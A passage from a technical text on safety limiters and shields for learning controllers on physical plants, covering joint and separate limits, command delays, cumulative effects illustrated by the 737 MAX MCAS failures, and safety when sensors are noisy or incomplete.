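*LC-Opt* (2025) offers a simulated liquid-cooling system for testing agents and a plan for moving them to real equipment. After simulation, engineers would test an agent on a small physical cooling system. They would then run it in "shadow mode" in a data centre, where it receives live measurements but the software records its commands without carrying them out. Finally, the agent would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

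Engineers can find conflicting constraints without risk by running the agent in shadow mode and counting how often no permitted action remains. They cannot observe feedback between subsystems this way, because the plant never responds to the agent's commands. Letting the agent control a small part of the plant tests how that part interacts with the existing controllers, but not how several learning agents would affect one another.

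### Correcting all the commands together

The most direct remedy is a joint limit, which a central limiter applies to all the proposed commands. For the pipe, the projection formula described earlier changes (6, 6) to (5, 5) and leaves (6, 2) unchanged. But the central limiter must receive every proposed command before any unit can act, so a network or computer failure affects all the units.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021), Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues tested a central safety layer on three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. The layer extended Dalal and colleagues' method by correcting all three agents' accelerations at once. With the layer in place, there were no collisions during training or testing under normal conditions.

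The researchers then made the task harder by adding a random disturbance after each step or by starting some episodes in unsafe states. They also compared two versions of the layer. The *hard* version required every action to satisfy all the constraints. The *soft* version could exceed a constraint, but incurred a large penalty for each unit of excess. The table gives the average number of collisions over 8,000 training episodes.

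| Condition | No safety layer | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Random disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

The hard version did worse because it often had no solution, which affected 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of those with disturbances. In those cases it could not correct the proposed actions, but the soft version still returned the action that best balanced small violations against small corrections. For the two machines that each need at least 5.5 degrees, a layer that treats only the pipe's limit as soft would choose (5.5, 5.5) and exceed that limit by 1 degree.

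Soft constraints cut collisions by about 98% compared with no safety layer, but still left about one collision for every two episodes. They lowered the average reward in the runs with unsafe starts, but not in those with disturbances. The published algorithm adds exploration noise after the safety correction, which may have caused some of the remaining collisions.

A soft constraint suits a comfort temperature better than a pressure that could burst a vessel. If no action is permitted for the vessel, the system should switch to a fallback that engineers have already shown to be safe.

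### Guarantees between subsystems

Central limiters that look further ahead can require too much computation. Brorholt and colleagues calculated shields for a simulated line of cars that had to stay between 0 and 200 metres apart. For three cars, with agents driving two of them, they stopped calculating a central shield after 12 hours because it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, calculating the central shield took 78 minutes. Calculating separate shields for the same problem took 3 seconds.

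Separate shields were impossible at first because no car can stop the one behind from hitting it. In this model a collision disables both cars, so the car that was hit can no longer control its distance from the one ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solved this by letting each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a collision, which that car's own shield guarantees. This method, known as *assume-guarantee reasoning*, needs no communication while the cars are driving.

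They also applied it to a simulated chemical plant with ten storage tanks. The agent for each tank controls its inflows but cannot stop its outflows. One of the tanks that supply consumers has two outflows and only one external inflow. Each flow is between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second, so at worst the tank loses 6.3 litres per second and gains 2.15. At that rate, a full 50-litre tank would be empty in about 12 seconds. Its shield therefore depends on the assumption that the other tanks feeding it never run dry, which their own shields guarantee.

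The same idea can make the two reactors with c = 0.2 safe, even though they fail the small-gain condition. Let each limiter guarantee that its reactor's deviation stays within ±10, and assume the same of the other reactor. The other reactor can then add at most 0.2 × 10 = 2 per step. For a positive deviation, the first limiter must enforce

u₁ ≤ 8 − 0.9 · x₁

as well as the original range of ±1. This leaves the agent its full range up to a deviation of about 7.8, then tightens until only −1 is permitted at 10. The second limiter follows the same rule, with the signs reversed for negative deviations. If both reactors start within ±10, they remain there, without either limiter measuring the other reactor.

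Separate limiters can be more cautious than necessary. If the first reactor is at 10 and the second is at zero, even an action of +1 would be safe, because the next deviation would be 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. A central limiter could permit that action, but the separate limiter must send −1 in case the second reactor is at 10.

The guarantees also depend on every limiter working. If someone disables the second reactor's limiter and that reactor reaches 15, the first moves from 10 to at least 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 even with full correction, so the fault spreads to a reactor whose own limiter still works.

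### Choosing the guarantees

Brorholt and colleagues chose their guarantees by hand and arranged them in a fixed order. Each shield could rely only on guarantees earlier in the order, which ruled out circular arguments. The reactors break this rule because each reactor's guarantee relies on the other's. The argument for the reactors is still valid because it advances one step at a time. If both deviations are within ±10 now, both limiters can keep them there at the next step.

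Adalat and colleagues use this kind of argument to check a set of mutual guarantees, which they call a *contract*. In their two-agent example, a guarantee that the second agent always chooses 0 allows the first to choose 1. This contract restores the best pair, (1, 0), but rules out (0, 1). Similarly, for the pipe, a guarantee that the second machine never exceeds 4 degrees allows the first to use 6.

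Some tasks are impossible without such guarantees. In one of Adalat and colleagues' simulations, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third passes through. The third must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. If the others may step off their plates at any time, its limiter must keep it out of the doorways. The third can cross if the others are guaranteed to stay until it reaches the goal. In three of the six tasks tested, no set of separate limits could meet the chosen safety requirement without such guarantees.

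Finding a useful contract takes work before training starts. In the largest tasks, the search covered up to 12,001 combinations of guarantees and certified up to 390 as safe. During training, the software tried certified contracts and favoured those that earned more reward. It changed contracts only between episodes, after a reset. A cooling plant that runs continuously has no resets, so engineers would have to check that its current state is safe under the new contract before switching.

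The certificates from Adalat and colleagues and the shields from Brorholt and colleagues both apply to finite models. Neither group tested its method on physical equipment, where engineers would first have to establish how strongly the subsystems affect one another.

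## Limits when effects are delayed or add up

In the reactor example, each command changed the temperature at the next step, so a limiter could let the agent use its full range until the deviation neared the edge. On many plants the effect arrives later, and a limiter that waits that long acts too late. Late effects have three causes, which need different corrections.

*Dead time* is the interval between sending a command and its first measurable effect, such as the time heated water takes to travel along a pipe to the thermometer. A *slow response* begins almost at once but takes a long time to finish, as when a heavy heating element has to warm up before it passes much heat to the water. *Accumulation* is the gradual build-up of something the equipment retains, such as heat in an insulated tank, charge in a battery or wear in a bearing. Each step may add only a little, but the total causes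 the damage.

### When the heating has to stop

Suppose full heating adds 1 degree per step to an insulated tank, after a dead time of 8 steps:

T(k+1) = T(k) + u(k − 8), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

The tank loses no heat, and its temperature must not exceed 80. During full heating, eight commands are always in transit, and they will add 8 degrees whatever the agent sends next. Heating commands must therefore stop when the thermometer reads 72. If a limiter waits until the reading is 80, the tank reaches 88. Cooling from that point would not prevent this, because cooling commands have the same dead time. If the agent switched at 80 from full heating to cooling by 1 degree per step, the temperature would still peak at 88 and stay above 80 for 15 steps.

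With a rate limit, the agent has to start lowering the command even earlier. If the command can fall by only 0.1 per step, the agent has to send 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to zero. These commands add another 4.5 degrees, so the agent must start lowering the command at 67.5 degrees. If the top command is U and the command can fall by at most r per step, the extra heating is U/2 × (U/r − 1), provided r divides U exactly.

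| Largest fall per step | Extra heating while the command falls | Reading at which the retreat must begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 71.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.02 | 24.5 | 47.5 |

The rate limit protects the heater from sudden changes in the command, but it also makes the agent slower to cut the heat. If only sudden increases harm the equipment, engineers can limit increases and let the command fall freely. Lowering the maximum command, U, also helps. With U = 0.5 and the command falling by 0.1 per step, commands already sent but not yet in effect add 4 degrees and the ramp down adds 1, so the agent can keep heating until 75 degrees.

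A slow response has a similar effect even without dead time. Suppose the heat first enters a metal element, which passes a tenth of the heat it holds to the water at each step. To warm the water by 1 degree per step, the element must hold enough heat to warm it by 10 degrees. The heating therefore has to stop at 70 degrees, and the water then takes 22 steps to gain 9 of the remaining 10 degrees. If the heater has the slow element, the dead time and the rate limit of 0.1, their effects add up, and the heating must start to decrease at 57.5 degrees.

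Engineers can calculate the heat in transit from the command log, but determining the heat in the element is harder because it requires a model of the element or a thermometer inside it.

### Which limits still hold

A fixed limit that is enough by itself on a plant without dead time is still enough when the commands arrive late. For the settling plant with a = 0.9 and U = 1, the bound of 10 followed only from the size of the commands, so the deviation stays within 10 for any dead time, provided that the commands already in transit also obeyed the limit.

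Limits that depend on the measured state do not have this advantage, because the measurement does not yet reflect the latest commands. On the diverging plant with a = 1.1 and U = 1, a dead time of 8 steps lets the deviation grow by a factor of 1.1^8, or 2.14, before the next command acts. If the eight commands already sent but not yet acting are all zero, the controller can recover from measured deviations of up to 4.7, compared with 10 without the dead time. If they are all +1, a measured deviation of zero will grow to 11.4, from which the controller cannot recover.

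### Why a one-step safety layer fails

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues divides the predicted excess by the command's effect on the next reading. In the tank, the next reading depends on the command sent eight steps ago, not on the present one. The present command's true effect on that reading is therefore zero, and the formula has no solution.

A trained network would probably estimate a small number instead of exactly zero. If the estimate is 0.001, the layer permits full heating until the reading is 80, then turns the heater off, and the tank reaches 88. If the estimate is −0.001, the layer acts as if heating cools the tank, so once the reading passes 80, it requests as much heating as the actuator allows.

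The estimate can also seem plausible but be useless. If the commands in the training data change slowly, the present command usually resembles the one sent eight steps earlier, so the network may learn to associate the warming with the present command and estimate a sensitivity close to 1. It will predict the next reading accurately as long as the heating stays steady, so measuring prediction error would not reveal the mistake. The layer then turns the heater off at 80, but the tank still reaches 88 because earlier commands are still taking effect.

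*Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for barrier functions. Where the command does not affect the barrier's rate of change, the plant must be safe without help from the controller. The tank at 79 with eight full commands in transit does not meet this condition.

### Why late penalties teach little

A penalty for overheating may not teach the agent to stop in time, because most learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives n steps later by the nth power of a *discount factor*, a number just below 1. The table shows how much weight remains.

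| Steps until the penalty | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 91% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

Suppose an action earns 1 point now and causes a 100-point penalty 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts for about half a point, so the agent does better by taking the action. Even if the agent knew exactly what the action would cause, it would do better by taking it unless the penalty exceeded about 194 points.

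A discount factor of 0.99 keeps most of the penalty's weight, but the agent has to learn which of 50 or more commands caused the damage, which usually takes more data. Engineers also have to adjust the factor when they change the length of a step. If they shorten the step from five minutes to one, a delay of 50 steps becomes 250, and a factor of 0.9 leaves almost none of the penalty. A factor of about 0.979 would give the same discount per hour as 0.9 did with five-minute steps.

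The dead time also causes the algorithm to associate the penalty with the wrong command. By the time the tank passes 80, the agent may already have turned off the heating, so the training record pairs the penalty with the correct action. The algorithm can learn to link the penalty to earlier commands, but only if its records distinguish a tank at 72 with eight full commands in transit from a tank at 72 with none. Even then, it learns from overheating that has already happened, and on real equipment the limiter has to prevent that overheating before the agent has learned anything.

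### Counting the commands in transit

The controller issued the commands that are still in transit, so it can keep them in a list and treat the list as part of the state. Adding these eight commands to the reading gives the tank a state with the Markov property, which the reading alone lacks.

The limiter can then predict the state in which the new command will act. In the tank, this is the present reading plus the sum of the commands in transit:

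predicted T = T(k) + u(k−1) + u(k−2) + … + u(k−8)

The limiter requires the new command to be at most 80 minus this prediction. At 72 with eight full commands in transit, the prediction is 80, so the limiter permits no heating. If no heat is in transit, the prediction is 72 and the agent may heat fully for eight more steps, which a fixed threshold of 72 would forbid even though it is safe. With a rate limit, the limiter must also add the heat that will arrive while the command falls.

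For a plant with one state that follows x(k+1) = a · x(k) + u(k − d), the prediction is

x(k+d) = a^d · x(k) + u(k−1) + a · u(k−2) + … + a^(d−1) · u(k−d)

Control engineers call this approach *predictor feedback*. It also fixes the safety layer, which can use the predicted temperature instead of the current one, and the command's effect nine steps ahead instead of its effect on the next reading. In training, engineers can also penalize the agent as soon as the predicted temperature exceeds the ceiling, rather than waiting for the tank to overheat.

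The list must contain the commands that the equipment received, which may differ from those the agent proposed. If engineers believe that the dead time is 4 steps when it is 8, the limiter counts only half the heat in transit, stops heating at 76 degrees and lets the tank reach 84. Unplanned heat adds a further error. If a neighbouring machine can add up to 0.2 degrees per step, the tank may gain 1.8 degrees from it by the time a new command has acted, compared with 0.2 degrees without dead time.

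The list of past commands is enough only when the delay is in the command. Kiss and colleagues (2022) also consider plants in which an earlier state affects the present one. In metal cutting, for example, a delayed effect of chip formation can cause vibration. For these plants, the limiter needs a record of past states.

### Predictor feedback in a following car

Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, prove that the predicted state follows the same equations as a plant without the delay, so barrier conditions still work if the controller evaluates them at the predicted state. The proof assumes that the plant stays safe during the first dead time, because the controller cannot recall commands sent before it started. This matters whenever a learning agent takes over from another controller. If the old controller was heating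 the tank at full power when the agent took over at 75, the tank will reach 83 even if the agent never heats it.

In one simulation, a car followed another. The controller commanded the following car's acceleration, and a barrier was meant to keep its speed, in metres per second, below twice its distance from the car ahead, in metres. The delay of a passenger car's powertrain was estimated at about 0.5 to 1 second, and the simulation used 1 second. With a safety filter that ignored this delay, the following car broke the constraint even while the car ahead kept a constant speed.

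A filter with a predictor kept the car safe until the car ahead braked. The prediction was based on the car ahead holding its speed for the next second, so it was wrong once that car slowed down. Molnar and colleagues then added a margin for braking of up to 2.5 m/s². When the car ahead braked at 2 m/s², the filter kept the following car within the constraint, though it followed slightly further behind than necessary.

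The margin grows quickly with the delay. Compared with constant speed, braking at 2.5 m/s² changes the other car's position by 1.25 m after one second and by 5 m after two. A predictor can compensate for the delay in the controller's own commands, but not for what another driver does in the meantime.

A delay can also change which manoeuvre is safe. In another of their simulations, a Segway had to pass under a moving obstacle. It leaned backwards and went under when there was no delay, but with a delay it approached the obstacle, reversed to make room, and then leaned forwards to pass under it.

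### Shields that allow for delay

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where measurements arrive late. When the shield checks the agent's next action, it has only an old state and the actions sent since then. It must therefore permit only actions that are safe in every state the plant might have reached.

They treated the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, with a finite number of states and actions. Their software calculates the shield in these steps:

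1. It finds all the actions that keep the agent safe without a delay, whatever the environment does.
2. It repeats the calculation for a delay of one step, then two, up to the longest delay the engineers expect. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the software discards it before continuing.
3. For each remaining combination of last observed state and actions sent since, it stores the set of permitted next actions.

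While the agent runs, the shield looks up this set of safe actions and replaces any action outside it. When several replacements are safe, the shield can choose the one that leaves the agent furthest from an unsafe state, averaged over all the states the agent might be in. Alternatively, it can favour actions that lead to states that would tolerate the longest delay. In tests on a small grid, the two rules usually chose the same action.

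The main test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cars approaching a crossing. The shield controlled one car's pedals when necessary and received delayed observations of the other car, which could accelerate, brake or coast at each half-second step. In the model, a car that brakes fully for three steps (1.5 seconds) ends up 4.5 m behind where it would be if it had accelerated fully, so a shield with a three-step delay has to allow for that whole range of positions.

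With longer delays, the shield braked earlier. It also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it prepared for dangerous behaviour by the other car that often did not happen. No collisions occurred in any tested scenario. The driver was CARLA's standard driving program, modified to be reckless, so the experiment did not test how a shield with delay affects learning.

Calculating the shield took 13, 48 and 167 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives 1.5 seconds for the same example without a delay. The model has about 1.15 million combinations of positions and speeds. Each extra step of delay triples the number of possible sequences of past actions, and each step after the first multiplied the computing time by about 3.5. If that growth continued, a delay of eight steps would take about a day.

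The caution also reduced performance. On the grid, a robot had to collect treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps for the rule that kept the robot furthest from unsafe states.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
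| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps cut the robot's score by more than a third. The first step of delay caused the largest loss, which suggests that removing even a short sensor delay may be worth the effort.

The guarantee applies only to the model, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues made pessimistic by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. In a second CARLA test, with pedestrians at a crossing, rounding positions and speeds still sometimes led to states for which the shield had no permitted action. The car broke no safety rule in these cases, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that the shield's behaviour is undefined when the real plant behaves in ways the model does not cover. Engineers would have to specify a fallback for such states.

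### When the state and command limits conflict

A limiter can use a prediction to calculate how much correction the plant needs, but the actuator may be unable to supply that much. Delay makes this more likely because a late correction usually has to be larger than an early one.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that sets how quickly its command changes. The command then becomes part of the state, so one barrier function can limit it while another protects the plant. Each barrier function restricts how quickly the command may change, and the filter searches for the smallest correction that satisfies both restrictions.

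Even without a delay, there may be no correction that satisfies both the barrier on the command and the barrier on the distance. In the paper's car-following example, the command may not exceed 1.96 m/s² in either direction. When the car is braking at 1.9 m/s², the barrier on the command lets the braking increase by only about 0.06 m/s² per second. If the barrier on the distance requires an increase of 0.5 m/s² per second, the filter cannot satisfy both, though it could satisfy either one alone.

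They derive a condition that engineers can check in advance. When the two barriers push the command in opposite directions, the change one requires must not exceed the change the other permits. They also redesign the distance barrier to include the distance the car needs to slow down at maximum braking, so the filter starts braking earlier. This reduces the number of states in which the barriers oppose each other, but engineers still have to check the rest. Adding a safety margin for prediction errors can make two compatible barriers incompatible, so engineers have to repeat the check with the margin included.

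In the simulation, the car started 105 m behind another that travelled at a constant 14 m/s. Its own speed was 20 m/s, it tried to reach 24 m/s, and its commands took 1.2 seconds to act. At the initial speeds, the gap shrinks by 7.2 m in that time. Kiss and colleagues compared four filters:

| Filter | Distance constraint | Acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | Broken | Broken |
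| Predicts with the correct delay | Kept | Kept |
| Predicts with half the delay, no margin | Broken | Not reported in the text |
| Predicts with half the delay, with a margin | Kept | Kept |

With the correct delay, the predictor reproduced the behaviour of a car without delay. The last filter shows that a margin can compensate for a large error in the delay, at least in this scenario. The proof covers prediction errors up to a size that depends on the margin. Larger errors can take the plant outside the safe set, but only by a bounded amount that grows with the error. The car ahead never braked in these simulations, so they do not test the case in which the simpler predictor failed in 2021. The paper leaves tests on physical equipment for future work.

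### Limits on totals

Effects that add up can cause damage even without any delay, as on the plant with a = 1. A state-dependent limit can prevent this if it tightens as the stored amount grows, for instance by reducing the permitted current as a battery charges.

Wear needs a different rule, because no later command can undo it. If a valve tolerates 10,000 strokes and an experiment lasts 100 days, the agent can average up to 100 strokes per day. Limiting the size of each stroke would not protect the valve from an agent that makes many small ones. Luo and colleagues required at least two hours between chiller switches in their experiments to limit wear.

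A running total may return to zero only when the store it tracks has emptied. An old aircraft-control function, which involved no learning, shows what can happen if a limit resets for another reason.

### A limit that reset itself

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted during manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

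Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser only a limited amount. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official report on the Lion Air crash, the size of the movement depended on the measured angle and the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound. AirInsight, citing the report, gives the maximum as 2.5 degrees. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser by the calculated amount regardless of its current position.

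The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. Releasing a switch reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later. KNKT traces this design to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. Each activation would then start from about the same position, so a limit on one activation would also limit the total movement.

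If the pilots undid only part of each movement, the rest added up. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction from its position level with the fuselage. Suppose it started there, each activation moved it by 2.5 degrees, and the pilots then reversed 1.5 degrees. It would be at 1 degree after the first cycle and 2 degrees after the second, and the third activation would take it to its stop, even though every activation was within the limit.

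On all Boeing 737s, another protection normally stops the stabiliser from moving in the nose-down direction when a pilot pulls the control column back. This cutout did not help because the designers disabled it whenever MCAS was active, so that MCAS could move the stabiliser in that direction while a pilot was pulling back.

The testing focused on single activations. According to AirInsight's account of the findings, the simulator tests for the hazard assessment never included a movement to the full 2.5 degrees. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing did not examine repeated erroneous activations.

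The FAA found that faulty data from a single sensor had activated MCAS, and that repeated commands had moved the stabiliser so far out of position that the pilots could not compensate using only the elevators, the surfaces moved by the control column. The FAA's review also lists problems with maintenance, warnings and the crews' responses, so the missing limit on total stabiliser movement was only part of the cause. Ethiopia had not finished investigating the second crash at the time of the review.

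Boeing changed the software in three ways that relate to this limit. MCAS now compares two sensors. After it activates because the measured angle is too steep, it cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value, so using the trim switch no longer resets it. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the elevators still have enough movement left for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch.

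## Limits when part of the state is not measured

MCAS activated because a single sensor gave a false angle. Any limit that depends on a measurement can fail when that measurement is wrong. Suppose the water tank's barrier condition is meant to keep the water at or below 70 °C, but the thermometer reads 1 degree low. If the agent always asks for full power, the water settles at about 70.9 °C while the thermometer reads 69.9 °C. The limiter applies its formula correctly at every step, and the log contains no violation.

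Often no sensor measures the important quantity, such as the amount of dirt inside a heat exchanger. Schoellig and colleagues note that many problems in learning-based control assume that sensors measure the full state, and they describe problems without such measurements as particularly challenging.

### Safe in every possible state

An action is known to be safe only if it is safe in every state consistent with the measurements so far. Suppose a heater can safely run at up to 10 kW when its heat exchanger is clean, but only up to 6 kW when the exchanger is dirty. If the measurements do not show whether the exchanger is clean, the limit is 6 kW.

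Even if engineers are 95% sure that the exchanger is clean, 6 kW is still the highest power that is certainly safe. They may accept the risk and permit 10 kW, but the risk does not average out over many steps. Dirt stays in place, so a fouled exchanger overheats every time the agent uses full power.

Measurements can shorten the list of possible states. Suppose that ten minutes at 6 kW warms the water by 8 degrees through a clean exchanger, but by only 6 degrees through a fouled one. With a thermometer accurate to half a degree, a rise of 8 degrees rules out fouling, and the limit becomes 10 kW. But the exchanger continues to collect dirt, so if it can foul within a week, the limiter must treat fouling as possible again a week after the test. At each step, the software therefore has to add every state the plant may have moved to, then remove those that are inconsistent with the new measurement.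 The shields for delayed observation followed the same rule, because a late measurement does not show the present state.

### When no action is safe

Sometimes the possible states have no safe action in common. Suppose a heater warms water in an outdoor pipe, and nobody measures the flow. The heater must supply at least 4 kW to keep the water from freezing at high flow, but anything above 3 kW boils it at low flow, so a compromise of 3.5 kW would be unsafe in either case.

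Engineers can respond in three ways:

- They can keep the plant out of such situations, for instance by not running the pipe in frost unless they know the flow. The idea of a recoverable set then applies to lists of possible states. A list is recoverable if one action is safe in all its states and leads to another recoverable list, whatever the next measurement turns out to be.
- They can add a sensor. It does not have to be accurate, as long as it can distinguish high flow from low.
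- They can hold a shutdown ready that is safe in both states, such as a valve that drains the pipe.

### Fixed limits and the worst hidden state

A fixed limit does not use a state estimate, so a false reading cannot loosen it. The 2.5 kW limit that keeps the tank at or below 70 °C in a 20 °C room works whatever the thermometer reads.

However, engineers must set a fixed limit for the worst hidden state. If nobody measures the room temperature and it may reach 30 °C, the limit has to be 2 kW. When the room is at 20 °C, the heater can then barely bring the water to its target of 60 °C. The heat exchanger's fixed limit has to be 6 kW, so if the exchanger is clean nine days out of ten, the agent loses 4 kW of usable power on those nine days. On plants whose state accumulates or diverges, no useful fixed limit is enough by itself, so engineers must also estimate the state.

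### Noise, bias, drift and missing variables

*Noise* is random error that differs from one reading to the next, so the readings scatter even when the plant is steady. Averaging reduces the scatter but introduces a delay. If each reading has noise of 0.5 degrees, the average of 25 readings has noise of 0.1 degrees. But if the thermometer takes one reading a minute, that average gives the tank's temperature about 12 minutes ago. With the heater at 3 kW and the water at 60 °C, the average is about 1.8 degrees too low, so averaging adds more error than it removes.

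*Bias* is a constant offset in a sensor's readings. The readings look normal, so engineers can find a bias only by comparing the sensor with something else, such as a second thermometer or water at a known temperature. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. A third can help identify which, unless two share the same fault.

*Drift* is a bias that changes slowly, as with the temperature sensors in the chiller plants. Feedback control can hide it. Suppose the agent holds the reading at 60 °C while the thermometer drifts 2 degrees low. The recorded temperature stays flat, and the only sign of drift is a slow rise in heater power from 2 to 2.1 kW, which a room at 18 °C would also cause. Any bound on the sensor's error must therefore cover the drift until the next calibration. If the error is at most 0.2 degrees after calibration and grows by up to 0.1 degrees a month, a sensor calibrated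 every six months needs a bound of 0.8 degrees.

A *missing variable* affects the plant, but no sensor measures it. The same readings and command then lead to different results at different times. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that engineers can also view such a plant as random or as changing over time. Persistent forecast errors help to distinguish a missing variable from noise. For example, a model fitted to a clean exchanger will overestimate the warming every time the heater starts while the exchanger is fouled. Earlier measurements can sometimes replace the missing variable. Those from the previous cycle did so for the engine's trapped gas, on the assumption that one past cycle is enough in stable operation. But if a variable stayed constant during data collection, its effect cannot be learned from the data, so tests on a clean exchanger cannot reveal the 6 kW limit.

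### Shields that track every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to models with a finite number of states. The software keeps a list of all the states that fit the agent's observations and actions so far. The shield permits an action only if every list that could result still leaves the agent a way to avoid all hazards and eventually reach its goal. Including the goal keeps the agent out of dead ends where the shield would have to block every action.

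In one simulated task, an agent had to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. It could see only nearby squares, but could use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point, the shield blocked moves to the south and east because the robot might have been there. The agent scanned instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

The shield needs a model that includes every transition that can occur, but it does not need their probabilities. Extra transitions in the model do not weaken the guarantee against hazards, though they can make the shield more cautious. The guarantee of reaching the goal requires exactly the right set of transitions. A missing transition can invalidate both guarantees. If the model of the heat exchanger did not allow a clean exchanger to become fouled, the shield would permit 10 kW indefinitely after a single test showed that the exchanger was clean.

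The calculation can also become very large, because 20 states can form more than a million different lists. Carr and colleagues' models included one with 270 states and another with 4,232, and each shield took at most a few minutes to calculate.

The table gives the average number of violations across six simulated grid tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
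|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, since the simulations matched the model. The last two rows show that gradually removing a shield greatly reduces the violations caused by an agent's dependence on it. Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the list of possible states. These agents still took unsafe actions, because the list shows which states the plant may be in now but not which actions will lead to danger.

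### Barrier functions with a margin for measurement error

When the sensors measure the whole state but with some error, a barrier function can include a margin for that error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that one command must satisfy the barrier condition in every state within the error bound. For a tank thermometer with an error of up to 1 degree, the worst case is the hottest possible water, so the limiter adds 1 degree to the reading. The agent can then use the full 3 kW only up to a reading of about 68.2 °C, instead of 69.2 °C, and at a reading of 69 °C it can use at most 2.5 kW. Even with the thermometer that reads 1 degree low, the water stays at or below 70 °C.

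On more complicated plants, the worst state is harder to find. Dean and colleagues instead tighten the barrier condition by

a + b × (size of the command)

where a and b are both proportional to the error bound. The first term covers uncertainty about how the plant moves by itself and how much margin remains. The second covers uncertainty about what the command will do, so larger commands need more margin. If the error bound is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. In practice, designers often make it a soft constraint, which gives up the guarantee.

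The method also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state, even if the software estimates that state imperfectly, so it does not cover cases where the measurements leave out a state variable. If a clean exchanger and a fouled one give identical readings, no error bound on those readings will distinguish them.

Even when no variables are missing, engineers may struggle to find a reliable bound on the estimate's error if the estimate comes from machine learning. Developers usually report the average error, but the guarantee depends on the largest. If 99 errors are 0.1 and one is 5, the average is about 0.15. Dean and colleagues trained an estimator on 800 images of a simulated Segway and assumed an error bound of 0.2. The robust filter kept the Segway within its limits, while an ordinary barrier filter did not. However, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, which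 exceeded the assumed bound, so the proof did not strictly cover that run.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) then tested the approach on a real Segway. The Segway used a camera to estimate its position as it drove forward at 1 m/s, and it had to stop before a line 2 m from its origin. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. A filter that allowed for errors of up to 0.4 m kept both the estimated and true positions within the limit.

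This is good evidence that measurement error can make a barrier function fail on hardware and that a margin can prevent this failure. But the Segway was following a requested speed rather than a learning agent's commands. An exploring agent might reach conditions where the camera's error exceeds 0.4 m.

Measurement errors also combine with timing errors. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulated a Segway that estimated its state from noisy sensors. An ordinary barrier kept it within half a metre of its starting point when the controller acted 40 times a second, but failed at 20 times a second or when commands were delayed by 30 milliseconds. A barrier condition that covered the whole range of possible states kept the Segway safe.

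### Learning the model from noisy readings

The shields and barrier functions above need a model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that learns this model during training. Like the stricter filter for Oh and colleagues' simulated car, its shield checks whether a backup controller could take over after the agent's next action. For each state, the shield predicts a region that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, and the first region allows for sensor noise. The shield permits the agent's action only if every region lies in the safe set and the last one also lies in a set where the backup controller can keep the plant indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

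The proof assumes that:

- the sensors measure every state variable, with random errors that average zero and have a known spread;
- disturbances stay within known bounds;
- engineers already have a backup controller and a set in which it can keep the plant;
- the learned model's stated uncertainty covers its actual errors.

These assumptions cover noise, but not bias, drift or missing variables. A constant bias would be especially hard to notice because it cancels out of the differences between successive readings, which the model learns from. The model could predict every future reading correctly while the plant was outside its true limit.

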